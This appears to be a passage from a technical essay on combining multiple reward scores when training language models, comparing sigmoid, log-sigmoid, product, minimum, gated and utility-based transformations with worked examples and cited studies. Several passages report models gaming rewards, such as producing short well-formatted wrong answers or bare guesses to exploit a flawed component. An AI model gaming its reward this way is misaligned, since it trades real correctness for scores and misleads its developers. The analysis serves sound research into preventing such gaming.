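A designer who squashes scores may not want the ordering of the raw sum, so it also matters which orderings a sum of transformed scores can express. Economists studied this as a question about utility. Debreu's 1960 paper *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* relies on a result about three families of parallel straight lines in a plane. On a graph of two scores, x and y, these are the lines where x is constant, the lines where y is constant and the lines that connect tied outcomes. A sum of transformed scores can express an ordering if stretching the two axes makes the lines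 of ties straight and parallel. For the raw sum, these lines are already straight, and stretching the axes unevenly bends them.

Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, extended Debreu's theorem. When at least three scores matter and the ordering has no sudden jumps, a sum can express the ordering if and only if it satisfies an independence condition. This condition requires that when two outcomes have the same score on one component, the choice between them does not depend on that score. Wakker adds that any two sums expressing the same ordering differ only by a positive factor and a constant. The common-slope condition follows, because x + y is one such sum.

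Some reasonable intentions violate the independence condition. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, describes a reward that adds points for correctness and grounding and subtracts penalties for cost, redundancy and actions. Each term counts whether or not the answer is correct, so the model can trade correctness for better-looking behaviour. A designer may want good behaviour to count only in correct answers, but squashing the terms separately can't achieve this, because the value of the behaviour would have to depend on the correctness score.

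With only two scores, independence isn't enough, and Wakker's theorem requires a further condition on ties. For smooth orderings, an equivalent test uses the exchange rate between the scores. In a sum, this rate is a function of one score divided by a function of the other. Suppose a unit of safety is worth 4 units of helpfulness when both scores are 0, 1 unit when safety is 2 and helpfulness is 0, and 8 units when safety is 0 and helpfulness is 5. It must then be worth 2 units when safety is 2 and helpfulness is 5. If the designer would set a different rate there, no pair of transformations will fit.

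### When the order survives anyway

Some comparisons keep their order under any increasing transformations of the scores. If one outcome is at least as good as another on every score and better on at least one, the sum of its transformed scores is higher, apart from ties that rounding creates. Fewer comparisons meet this condition as the number of components grows. If the scores are independent and never tie, one of two random outcomes is better on every score half the time with two components, but only one time in sixteen with five.

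A finite set of outcomes can also keep its order if the distortions are too small to close the gaps between totals. Suppose there are n components, the smallest gap between raw totals is d, and each transformation stays within ε of a line with slope a. The transformed total then stays within nε of a line with slope a, so the order survives if 2nε is less than ad. For example, the raw totals of answers A to D are at least 1 apart. If the designer divides their scores by 10 before applying the sigmoid, the results stay within 0.0044 of a line with slope 0.025. With two components, 2nε is 0.0176, which is less than 0.025, so the raw order survives, including its mistake of ranking B above A. But a policy in training keeps producing new answers, and some may have raw totals too close together for this guarantee to apply.

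The condition can still apply when the scores don't vary freely, as when answers to a dangerous question tend to become less safe as they become more helpful. The slope argument only uses small trades, so it works inside any small rectangle of attainable scores. Overlapping rectangles must have the same slope, so the slope is the same throughout any connected region, even a narrow band. Different slopes are possible only if the outcomes form separate clusters, such as refusals and full answers, whose raw totals don't overlap.

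Chateauneuf and Wakker (1993), in *From local to global additive representation*, use a similar patching argument to study orderings on irregular regions. They also show why checking only similar outcomes is risky. In one example, the ordering agrees with the sum of two scores around every outcome, but it ranks (−1.4, 1.6) above (1.6, −1.4) when both total 0.2. This can happen because the outcomes with that total lie in disconnected parts of the region, so no chain of nearby ties links them.

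### The four answers after squashing

Applying the sigmoid to both scores of answers A to D and adding the results gives these totals:

| Answer | Raw scores (safety, helpfulness) | Squashed safety | Squashed helpfulness | Sum | Units of helpfulness that one unit of safety is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 1.762 | 1 |
| B | 0, 5 | 0.500 | 0.993 | 1.493 | 38 |
| C | −4, 1 | 0.018 | 0.731 | 0.749 | 0.09 |
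| D | −6, 2 | 0.002 | 0.881 | 0.883 | 0.02 |

The sigmoid sum puts A above B, as intended, but it reverses C and D, which the raw sum had ranked correctly.

At B, the sigmoid's slope is 0.25 for safety, its maximum, and 0.0066 for helpfulness, where the curve is nearly flat. The ratio of these slopes is the exchange rate of 38. This rate holds only for small changes, because the curve gets steeper as helpfulness falls. Raising B's safety by a full unit would make up for lowering its helpfulness from 5 to about 1.2, a drop of 3.8 units rather than 38. A still ranks first, because moving from B to A gains 0.381 on safety and loses 0.113 on helpfulness.

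At C, safety is on the flat part of the curve and helpfulness is near the steepest part. Moving from C to D lowers the safety reward by 0.016 and raises the helpfulness reward by 0.150. C's entire safety reward is 0.018, so no fall in safety can reduce the total by more than that, and raising helpfulness from 1 to 1.1 would more than make up for it. The sigmoid sum therefore penalizes a loss of safety most when an answer is about acceptable, and hardly at all when it is already dangerous.

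### Giving up on a failing component

Below its centre, the sigmoid is convex, so each further unit of improvement adds more reward than the last. A policy that has to choose which components to improve can therefore gain more reward by abandoning some and concentrating on the rest than by improving them all a little.

Two scores are enough to see this. Suppose a policy can trade one score for the other, unit for unit, so that their total stays at 2m. Writing the scores as m + t and m − t, the sum of sigmoids is

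1 + sinh(m)/(cosh(m) + cosh(t)).

Here sinh(m) has the same sign as m, and cosh(t) grows as the scores move apart. For a fixed positive total, the reward is therefore highest when the scores are equal, while for a fixed negative total it rises as they move apart. D, whose total is −4, gets a reward of 0.883, whereas two equal scores of −2 would give only 0.238. If the total is 0, every split gives a reward of 1, so an answer that scores 0 on both components ties with one that scores 20 for helpfulness and −20 for safety.

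Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids*, study this problem with many components and limited resources. They call a function sigmoidal if it is convex up to some point and concave after it. In one example, a bidder divides a budget among 36 goods, and the chance of winning each good is a sigmoid function of the bid. For all but the least valuable goods, the chance reaches about a half when the bid is 30% of the good's value. The budget is only 20% of the total value, so bidding in proportion to value would put the bids for those goods on the convex part of the curve. In the best solution, nearly every bid is either on the concave part or as low as possible. Udell and Boyd describe this as a general feature of allocation problems: the optimum either makes full use of the steep part or "gives up on the coordinate entirely".

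The same arithmetic applies to reward components. Suppose five components all start at −4, and a policy has ten units of effort, and each unit raises one component by 1.

| Where the effort goes | Final scores | Sum of sigmoids |
|---|---|---|
| Equally to all five | −2 each | 0.60 |
| Equally to three | three at −0.67, two at −4 | 1.05 |
| Equally to two | two at 1, three at −4 | 1.52 |
| To one | one at 6, four at −4 | 1.07 |

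All four plans have the same raw total, but the sigmoid sum is highest for the one that finishes two components and leaves three as bad as before. Udell and Boyd find how far a component is worth raising by drawing a line from the curve at the component's lowest score to the point where the line just touches the curve higher up. For a lowest score of −4, that point is at about 1.5. The average reward per unit of effort is highest there, so stopping halfway would waste much of the effort.

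Finding the best allocation is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Udell and Boyd's method checks bounds across the whole range of allocations. Reinforcement learning usually improves a policy in small steps, so it may settle on whichever components improved early, even if other components would have given a higher reward.

This incentive to give up arises only when components conflict. If a policy can improve all of them together, the optimum still improves all of them. Even then, training may do little to improve a failing component, because the sigmoid's slope at −6 is about a hundredth of its slope at 0.

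Abandoning a component is sometimes the right choice. Udell and Boyd also model a presidential campaign in which the winner of a state takes all its electoral votes, so a campaign loses little by giving up on a hopeless state. Safety is different, because excellence in other ways doesn't make an unsafe answer acceptable.

Transformations whose slope keeps falling as the score rises have the opposite effect. *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) proposes functions meant to protect the worst-performing objective without ignoring the others. One of them is ln(x + 1) for positive scores and 1 − e^(−x) for the rest. Applied to the four answers, it gives totals of about 2.2, 1.8, −53 and −401, which is the intended order. However, its penalties grow exponentially without limit, which brings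 back the large rewards that squashing was meant to avoid. The log-sigmoid's penalties grow only in proportion to the score.

### Scale and centre as hidden weights

Designers usually choose weights deliberately, but the scale and centre of each sigmoid also affect the exchange rate. If a component with weight w goes through σ(k(x − c)), a small improvement in x raises the reward by

wk · σ′(k(x − c)),

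where σ′ is the sigmoid's slope. The exchange rate between two components is the ratio of two such expressions, so each component's k and c matter as much as its w.

At the centre, doubling k has the same effect as doubling the weight. Further away it can have the opposite effect, because a steeper curve flattens sooner. Doubling k from 1 to 2 makes a component more influential within about 1.1 units of its centre and less influential beyond that. Three units from the centre, the component has about a ninth of its former influence. A designer who increases k to emphasise safety therefore gives less protection against very unsafe answers.

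Moving the centre can matter even more. At answer B, one unit of safety is worth 38 units of helpfulness, but only 1 if the designer moves the centre for helpfulness from 0 to 5. This is a particular problem for scores from reward models, whose zero point can be arbitrary for each prompt. As Wang and colleagues point out, a non-linear transformation is sensitive to that shift, so the exchange rate can vary arbitrarily between prompts.

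Raw sums are also sensitive to scale, as *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) notes. But changing a component's units in a raw sum multiplies its influence by the same amount everywhere, so the designer can undo the change by adjusting the weight. Smith and colleagues give each objective a separate scale factor inside its transformation, which at least makes the choice of scale visible. In their experiments, they left these factors at 1 and adjusted the environment's rewards instead, which has the same effect.

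Designers often correct for differences in scale by dividing each component by its standard deviation. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) estimates the standard deviations from about 5% of the training set, sets the initial weights to their inverses and then doubles the weight of the topic reward. This keeps the designer's intended emphasis separate from differences in scale. With squashed scores, though, such weights can quickly become outdated. If typical safety scores rise from 0 to 4 during training, the slope of the sigmoid falls by a factor of 14, which reduces the influence of safety.

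The four answers show that suitable settings can be hard to find by adjusting one thing at a time. If the designer multiplies all scores by the same k, A ranks above B only when k is above about 0.40, and C ranks above D only when k is below about 0.38, so no value works for both pairs. Keeping k at 1 and moving only the centre for safety also fails, because A ranks above B only when the centre is above about −1.9, and C ranks above D only when it is below about −2.5.

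Increasing the weight on safety works for these four answers if the weight is at least 9.7. If two answers had the same helpfulness scores as C and D but safety scores of −6 and −8, the weight would have to be about 70. Each further drop of two units in both safety scores multiplies the required weight by about seven, so no fixed weight is enough for the whole range.

Changing the scale and centre together gives a less extreme solution. With k = 0.5 and a centre of −2.5 for safety, and the helpfulness sigmoid unchanged, the four totals are 1.785, 1.771, 1.052 and 1.029, in the intended order. But the kind of reversal seen with C and D still happens at lower safety scores, for answers that were not among the four. With the same settings, an answer with safety −10 and helpfulness 2 gets 0.904, while one with safety −8 and helpfulness 1 gets 0.791.

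## Choosing a rule for combining the scores

If adjusting each sigmoid can't remove the reversals, a designer can change the rule that combines the scores. The table shows the results of applying seven rules to the four answers, with x for safety and y for helpfulness.

| Rule | Formula | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | x + y | 4 | 5 | −3 | −4 | B, A, C, D |
| Sum of sigmoids | σ(x) + σ(y) | 1.762 | 1.493 | 0.749 | 0.883 | A, B, D, C |
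| Sum of log-sigmoids | log σ(x) + log σ(y) | −0.254 | −0.700 | −4.331 | −6.129 | A, B, C, D |
| Product of sigmoids | σ(x)σ(y) | 0.776 | 0.497 | 0.013 | 0.002 | A, B, C, D |
| Geometric mean of sigmoids | √(σ(x)σ(y)) | 0.881 | 0.705 | 0.115 | 0.047 | A, B, C, D |
| Minimum | min(x, y) | 2 | 0 | −4 | −6 | A, B, C, D |
| Soft minimum of sigmoids | average weighted towards the lower score | 0.881 | 0.539 | 0.038 | 0.013 | A, B, C, D |

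Five of the seven rules give the intended order, so these answers aren't enough to choose between them. The five rules differ in how large a gain on one score makes up for a loss on the other, and in how they rank gambles.

### Weighted sums

A weighted raw sum, w₁x + w₂y, where x is safety and y is helpfulness, values a unit of safety at w₁/w₂ units of helpfulness, whatever the scores are. This works well when the components are substitutes, such as two costs in the same currency. It works much less well when one component must not fail, because a high enough score on an easy component can make up for any failure on a hard one.

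Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, saw this happen when they trained a language model on mathematics with equal weights for accuracy, format and length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. Their remedy is to raise the weights of lagging components during training. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% after training with changing weights. But with changing weights, the reward no longer ranks answers in one fixed order, since two answers can swap places from one stage of training to the next.

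Giving the easy component a small fixed weight does not reliably prevent a model from exploiting it either. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) gave correctness a weight of 0.9 and deliberately added a flawed component, with a weight of 0.1, that rewarded any negative final answer. Only about 5% of the problems had negative answers. The 4-billion-parameter model still solved 62% of problems within four attempts, compared with 63% when trained on correctness alone. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gave negative answers almost every time and solved 4%, compared with 48%. Li and colleagues say small weights offer weak protection partly because their training method rescales rewards within each group of answers.

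### Log-sigmoid sums and products

For a sum of log-sigmoids, one unit of safety is worth (1 − σ(x))/(1 − σ(y)) units of helpfulness. This rate is 75 at B, 3.7 at C and 8.4 at D. The sum of sigmoids gave a rate below 0.1 at both C and D, so using log-sigmoids gives safety much more weight relative to helpfulness at those points.

It also limits how much a high score on one component can offset a low score on the other. Raising D's helpfulness above 2 adds at most 0.127 to the total, which offsets a loss of about 0.13 units of safety. But when both scores are very low, the rule behaves like a raw sum because both slopes are close to 1. An answer that scores −10 on both components almost ties with one that scores −20 for safety and 5 for helpfulness. A designer who considers the second answer far worse needs a penalty that gets steeper as scores fall.

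The product of sigmoids ranks guaranteed outcomes the same way as the log-sigmoid sum, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If one factor halves, another must double to keep the product unchanged, which is impossible if that other factor is already above a half. The product cannot exceed its smallest factor. With many components, though, small shortfalls can greatly reduce the product. Ten components at 0.9 give about 0.35, the same as nine components at 1 and one at 0.35. Taking the geometric mean turns the 0.35 back into 0.9 without changing how guaranteed outcomes are ranked.

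*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI multiplied two scores to train GPT-5. One reward model scores helpfulness from 0 to 1, another scores safety from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product. A severe violation of the content policy has a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A perfectly safe refusal with no helpfulness would also get 0 and tie with a dangerous answer. OpenAI's helpfulness score reduces this problem by giving credit for a clear explanation and safe alternatives.

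In a controlled comparison with a model trained to refuse, the new method made answers safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes. Safety on plainly malicious requests stayed about the same. OpenAI changed both the reward and the earlier stage of training on example answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores.

### Desirability functions in engineering

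Industrial engineers have combined bounded scores by multiplication for decades. Kuhn (2016), in *The desirability Package*, traces the approach to Harrington's work of 1965: put every measurement on a scale from 0 to 1, then maximise the geometric mean. Derringer and Suich supplied a widely used set of curves in 1980. For a measurement Y that should be high, the engineer chooses an unacceptable level L and a satisfactory level T. The desirability is 0 below L, 1 above T, and

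d = ((Y − L)/(T − L))^s

in between. An exponent s above 1 keeps the desirability low until Y is close to T, while an exponent below 1 gives most of the credit early. A single 0 makes the geometric mean 0, so one unacceptable property rules out the whole product.

*Multiple responses*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, works through Derringer and Suich's example of a rubber compound for tyre treads. The engineers could vary the amounts of silica, a coupling agent and sulphur. They wanted high resistance to abrasion and high stiffness, with stretch and hardness inside set ranges. After 20 trial runs, they fitted an equation to each property and used the equations to search for the best recipe. That recipe's four desirabilities were 0.34, 1.00, 0.49 and 0.76, with a geometric mean of 0.596.

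Of the 20 trial runs, 18 missed at least one limit, so their overall desirability is 0. The engineers could still find a good recipe because they had the separate measurements. A policy that received only the overall score couldn't learn which of the 18 failures came close. A product of sigmoids does rank the failures, because a sigmoid never reaches 0, but the differences are small. C and D differ by 0.011.

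### Minimum and soft minimum

If the combined score is the minimum of the two, no gain on the higher score can make up for a loss on the lower one. This suits a system that is only as good as its weakest part. The scores must be in comparable units, because the rule compares them directly. Applying the same sigmoid to both leaves the ranking unchanged, but using sigmoids with different centres can change which score is lower. The minimum also doesn't depend on how far the higher score exceeds the lower one, so A, with 2 on both, ties with an answer that has 2 for safety and 10 for helpfulness.

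A soft minimum gives the better components some influence. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, pass each error in the plasma's shape or current through a clipped sigmoid and combine the results as

S = Σ wᵢxᵢe^(αxᵢ) / Σ wᵢe^(αxᵢ),

where xᵢ is now the squashed score. This is a weighted average, and a negative α shifts the weight towards low scores. With α near 0 the rule is close to an ordinary average, and below about −5 the reward nearly equals the worst component. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* uses α = −5, as does the table of four answers.

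The formula can lower the reward when a component improves. Improving a component also reduces its weight, and once the component is more than 1/|α| above the soft minimum (0.2 for α = −5), the second effect is larger. For example, B has a safety score of 0 and a helpfulness score of 5, and gets a reward of 0.539. Lowering its helpfulness score to 1 would raise the reward to 0.555. The function −(1/k) log(average of e^(−kxᵢ)) avoids this because it rises whenever any score rises.

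A minimum can also be taken across time. Yang and colleagues describe work on reward models that score each step of a language model's reasoning. In that work, defining value as the minimum of future rewards, instead of the usual sum, substantially reduced reward hacking.

Even so, a minimum doesn't guarantee that training will find balanced behaviour. Li and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3 model to be correct and to use fewer than 200 tokens, scoring each property as 0 or 1. With these scores, the minimum and the product are the same, because both equal 1 only when an answer is correct and short. The model learned to write bare guesses of about nine tokens and solved 22% of problems within four attempts. Of its answers, 20% were correct and short, compared with 12% after training on correctness alone, so training did improve what the reward measured. But a different reward raised this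 share to 33%, which shows that training with the minimum had settled on a worse solution.

### Strict priority, thresholds and gates

The reward that reached 33% gives one component priority. In the strictest form of priority, safety decides every comparison and helpfulness only breaks ties. This rule ranks the four answers correctly, but it would also put an answer with safety 2.01 and helpfulness −10 above A. With scores from a reward model, such a small difference in safety could easily be noise.

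A single reward number cannot give safety strict priority over helpfulness if both scores vary continuously. Each safety score would need a separate interval of reward values, but there are uncountably many safety scores and the number line can hold only countably many non-overlapping intervals. If safety comes in whole steps and helpfulness varies by at most 10, a raw sum with a weight above 10 on safety ranks guaranteed outcomes by safety first.

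A threshold softens the priority by ignoring any safety beyond a set level. The rule ranks outcomes by safety below that level and by helpfulness above it. With the threshold at 0, A and B are both safe enough, so B wins on helpfulness, contrary to the intended ordering. With the threshold at 1, B falls short and A wins. Thresholds suit tasks with a real limit, such as a legal maximum, where a wider margin has no value.

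Li and colleagues use a gate, under which the secondary component counts only when the primary one succeeds. If P is 1 for a correct answer and A is 1 for a short one, the reward is

P(1 + λA)/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1, a wrong answer gets 0, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct short answer 1. A sum of separately squashed scores can't make the reward for brevity depend on correctness in this way. After training with this reward, the larger Qwen3 model solved 58% of problems within four attempts, and its answers were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone.

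The gate still lets a policy trade some accuracy for brevity. A policy whose answers are always correct but long earns the same average reward as one whose answers are correct and short half the time and wrong otherwise. Reducing λ to 0.25 raises the reward for a correct long answer to 0.8, so the brief policy would have to be right 80% of the time to match it. Li and colleagues prove that the gate favours careful work over the shortcut for any positive λ, but their model assumes that careful work produces correct short answers as often as the shortcut does.

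### Soft maximin for agents with several objectives

Maximising the worst score is called maximin. Smith and colleagues look for a compromise between maximin and a raw sum, partly because when an agent has dozens of objectives, every action may harm at least one of them. Under strict maximin, the agent would then do nothing, which they call decision paralysis. They suggest that the agent ask a human for help when this happens.

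The simplest function they propose is 1 − e^(−x), applied to each score before adding. For a sum of two such terms, one unit of safety is worth e^(y−x) units of helpfulness, so the rate depends only on the gap between the scores. At both B and C, the gap is 5 and the rate is 148. Gains above about 1 hardly count under this function, so another version adds x to it. A third version leaves performance untransformed and squares the size of any safety violation.

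Smith and colleagues compared several functions with a rule that put a thresholded safety objective first, using four small grid worlds. Their preferred function was logarithmic for gains and exponential for losses. During learning, it scored 6.5 in a task with breakable bottles, compared with 1.8 for the threshold rule, but in a box-pushing task it scored −10.3, compared with 10.8 for the threshold rule. After learning, the best of the new functions and the threshold rule performed about equally well.

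These results come from transforming the agent's predicted return for each objective. When Smith and colleagues transformed the rewards instead, the advantage in the breakable-bottles task disappeared. The experiments therefore provide little evidence for using this function rather than a well-chosen threshold to transform rewards.

### The Inada Reward Transformation

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, tested a similar idea on a language model. They start from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe how satisfaction depends on consumption: more is always better, each extra unit adds less, and the first units matter enormously. Their transformation of a score r is

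IRT(r) = U(r − τ + 1) if r > τ, and β(r − τ) if r ≤ τ,

where U(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or ln C when γ = 1. The threshold τ marks a satisfactory score, β sets the penalty for falling below it, and γ sets how quickly further gains lose value. With β = 1, γ = 0 and τ = 0, the score stays as it was.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues started the policy and both reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, from Gemma 2B, a small Google model. They trained the reward models on human comparisons published by Anthropic, then trained the policy for 20,000 steps with a KL penalty, which discourages large departures from the starting model. They transformed only the harmlessness reward and added the raw helpfulness reward to it. Using a search on validation data, they chose β = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0 for the transformation, which doubles negative scores and replaces each positive score r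 with ln(1 + r). The baseline added the two raw rewards.

A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, judged which of two answers was better. The win rates leave out ties:

| Setting | Harmlessness wins | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness wins | Helpfulness ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected (β = 2, γ = 1) | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| No extra penalty on low scores (β = 1, γ = 1) | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |
| No flattening of high scores (β = 2, γ = 0) | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |

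Counting ties, the judge preferred the transformed model on harmlessness in about 34% of comparisons and the baseline in about 11%. Without the extra penalty on low scores, the model gave evasive answers and its helpfulness fell sharply. This is surprising, because a weaker penalty for harm should make an empty but safe answer less attractive. Without the flattening, the two win rates average 62.5%, compared with 63.5% for the selected setting, so the logarithm seems to have contributed little.

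The study is modest evidence for the transformation because its judge came from the same model family as the policy and no people rated the answers. The baseline was also weak. Its answer to a question about checking a surge protector included a disclaimer that it was not a doctor. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that the results are sensitive to the parameters and may not carry over to larger models.

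Applying the selected settings to the safety score alone gives the four answers totals of 3.10, 5, −7 and −10. B still ranks above A because helpfulness keeps its full value. Transforming both scores gives totals of 2.20, 1.79, −7.31 and −10.90, which puts the answers in the intended order.

### Rules that agree on answers and disagree on gambles

Suppose one policy always gives B, while another gives A 90% of the time and D 10% of the time. The mixed policy has a higher expected product (0.698 against 0.497) but a lower expected log-sigmoid sum (−0.841 against −0.700). The two rules rank every pair of guaranteed answers identically, but they can rank policies with random answers differently because the product is a nonlinear function (the exponential) of the sum.

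The next table gives the highest share of D at which a mixture of A and D still ranks above always giving B. The last column repeats the calculation with D's safety score lowered from −6 to −20.

| Rule | Share of D | Share if D's safety is −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum of sigmoids | 43% | 43% |
| Product of sigmoids | 36% | 36% |
| Geometric mean of sigmoids | 21% | 20% |
| Minimum of raw scores | 25% | 9% |
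| Sum of log-sigmoids | 7.6% | 2.2% |
| Inada transformation of both scores | 3.1% | 1.0% |

Under the three bounded rules, the limit on dangerous answers hardly changes when those answers become disastrous, whereas under the unbounded rules it falls as the answers get worse. The geometric mean also allows far less risk than the product, even though taking a root never changes the ranking of guaranteed outcomes.

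If each sigmoid value is the probability that an answer passes on that property, and the two properties are independent, the expected product is the share of answers that pass on both. A designer who wants to maximise that share should prefer the mixed policy, where it is 70%. The log-sigmoid sum, which Wang and colleagues derive from a different probability argument, suits a system in which every answer has to pass. The chance that ten answers all pass is about 0.0009 for ten Bs and 0.0002 for nine As and one D.

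That caution can bring back the outlier problem in training, because a single answer with a score of −20 can outweigh dozens of ordinary ones. Putting a floor under the score limits the damage, but every answer below the floor then counts as equally bad.

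## Applying the sigmoid to a learned reward model

In the example of the four answers, a score of 0 means "acceptable", so it makes sense to centre the sigmoid there. A reward model's scores have no such reference point. The model is usually a language model with an extra output that gives each answer a single number, learned from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The designer has to decide where to centre the sigmoid and whether using one improves training at all.

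### Why the zero point is arbitrary

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model of how people choose. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

The reward model uses a sigmoid to convert the difference between two options' scores into the probability that one is chosen over the other. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points gives the higher-scoring option an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. This sigmoid is part of the model whether or not the designer later squashes the scores.

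Adding the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all these probabilities unchanged, and the number can differ from prompt to prompt. The comparisons therefore can't determine this shift, which Wang and colleagues write as C(x). A score of 2 has a definite meaning only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

If a sigmoid is applied directly to the scores, adding a constant to them changes the training signal, though it shouldn't. Suppose two answers score 1 and 3. Their squashed scores differ by 0.22. If the reward model had learned 5 and 7 instead, it would make the same prediction about which answer people prefer, but the squashed scores would differ by only 0.006. Training would then favor the higher-scoring answer strongly on some prompts and barely on others, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers.

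Centring solves this problem if the reference score comes from another answer to the same prompt, because both scores contain the same shift and subtracting one from the other removes it. The squashed score σ(r − r_ref) is then also the predicted probability that the answer beats the reference answer.

### What a KL penalty does with the score

Designers rarely let a policy maximise a learned reward freely, and usually add a KL penalty. For a single prompt, let π₀ be the starting model, π the trained one, u(y) the reward for answer y after any transformation, and β the strength of the penalty. Training then maximises

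(average of u under π) − β KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The KL divergence is 0 if the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. The best policy has an exact formula:

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(u(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange the formula to get u(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, and substitute this for u in the objective. The result is

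β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches 0 only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

Training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by a factor e^(u/β)/Z, called its boost here. The ratio of two answers' boosts is e^((u₁ − u₂)/β). Any increasing transformation of the reward keeps the boosts in the same order, but it can change the ratios between them. A better answer can still end up less common than a worse one if it was rare before training.

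Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the optimum, because Z cancels it. The arbitrary shift in raw scores therefore has no effect, and neither does centring them without squashing. Multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant.

No policy with the same average KL divergence from the starting model as π*, the optimal policy for the raw score, has a higher average raw score. If one did, it would also have a higher value of the objective that π* maximises. So a designer who fully trusts the score and can train to the optimum gains nothing from squashing it. Squashing can help if the score is wrong in places, if the designer wants something other than a high average score, or if training never gets near the optimum.

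Best-of-n selection samples n answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the ranking matters, so applying an increasing transformation to a single score doesn't change which answer is kept unless it creates ties. If an answer scores higher than a share q of the starting model's answers, selection multiplies its probability by about nq^(n−1), which is never more than n. With several reward components, transforming each one before adding them can still change which answer is kept.

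### The centred log-sigmoid

The centred log-sigmoid comes from Wang and colleagues, who began by asking what training should produce. Their goal is a model that answers as the starting model would if it gave only good answers. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given that it is good is proportional to

π₀(y) × P(good | y).

Raising the second factor to the power 1/β lets the designer adjust how strongly goodness counts. This target matches the KL-penalised optimum if u(y) = log P(good | y). If "good" means that people would prefer the answer to a reference answer, the Bradley-Terry model gives that probability as σ(r − r_ref), so the reward should be

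u = log σ(r − r_ref).

The effect is largest for answers that are already very good. In an example from the paper, one answer has a 0.99 chance of beating the reference and another has a 0.999 chance, a difference a reader would hardly notice. With β = 1, the raw score boosts the second answer about 10 times as much as the first, while the log-sigmoid boosts it about 1.01 times as much. The penalty is often much weaker in practice. With β = 0.1, the raw score's factor grows to about 11 billion, while the log-sigmoid's grows to 1.09.

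The table extends the example to worse answers and to the plain sigmoid. Each entry shows how many times larger the better answer's boost is when β = 1.

| Chances of beating the reference | Raw score | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 against 0.99 | 10.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 against 0.1 | 9 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 against 0.001 | 10.1 | 10 | 1.01 |

The two squashing functions agree at the top and differ at the bottom.

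With several components, the goal is an answer that is good on every property. If the judgements are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of the log-sigmoids. In the paper's two-property example, the raw sum could not separate an answer that was good on both properties from one that was weak on the first. Adding the log-sigmoids gives the balanced answer about 1.8 times the boost of the other. The judgements must be independent for each particular prompt and answer, which can fail when, for example, two reward models both overrate long answers and so tend to be wrong together.

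The reference determines where the reward flattens. If it is too low, the reward saturates while the answers still need work. If it is too high, nearly every answer lies on the straight part of the curve, where the transformation has almost no effect. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. A refusal is not a useful standard for helpfulness, so they drew 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and trained an estimator of the 85th percentile of their scores. When they combined the two properties, they lowered the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. They used no explicit weights, because lowering a component's reference makes it saturate sooner and shifts effort to the other.

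They tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with reward models of 220 million parameters trained on Anthropic's human comparisons. They trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which uses a critic. At every KL distance from the starting model, policies trained on the transformed reward beat that model more often than policies trained on the raw reward, as measured by both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 judge. The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the small ones, so it may share some of their mistakes.

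The model trained on the transformed reward also gave fewer answers with very low or very high scores. Training on the raw reward encouraged writing everything as a list and telling people to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer. Both habits score well without improving the answer, and both were much less common after training on the transformed reward.

When two properties were combined, an answer counted as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both. The baseline was a weighted sum of raw scores, using the best of nine weights. The transformed sum produced more wins than the baseline, both in training and in best-of-n selection with up to 191 answers. Selection involves no training that could become unstable and depends only on the order of the totals, so the gain there must come from a better ranking of answers.

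In a separate test on helpfulness, centring the raw score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the formula for the optimum predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid without centring gave worse results than using the raw score, which fits the argument about arbitrary shifts.

### Preference As Reward

Fu and colleagues use the plain sigmoid instead. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), draws M answers to the prompt from the starting model and sets the reward to

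(1/M) Σ σ(r − r_ref,m),

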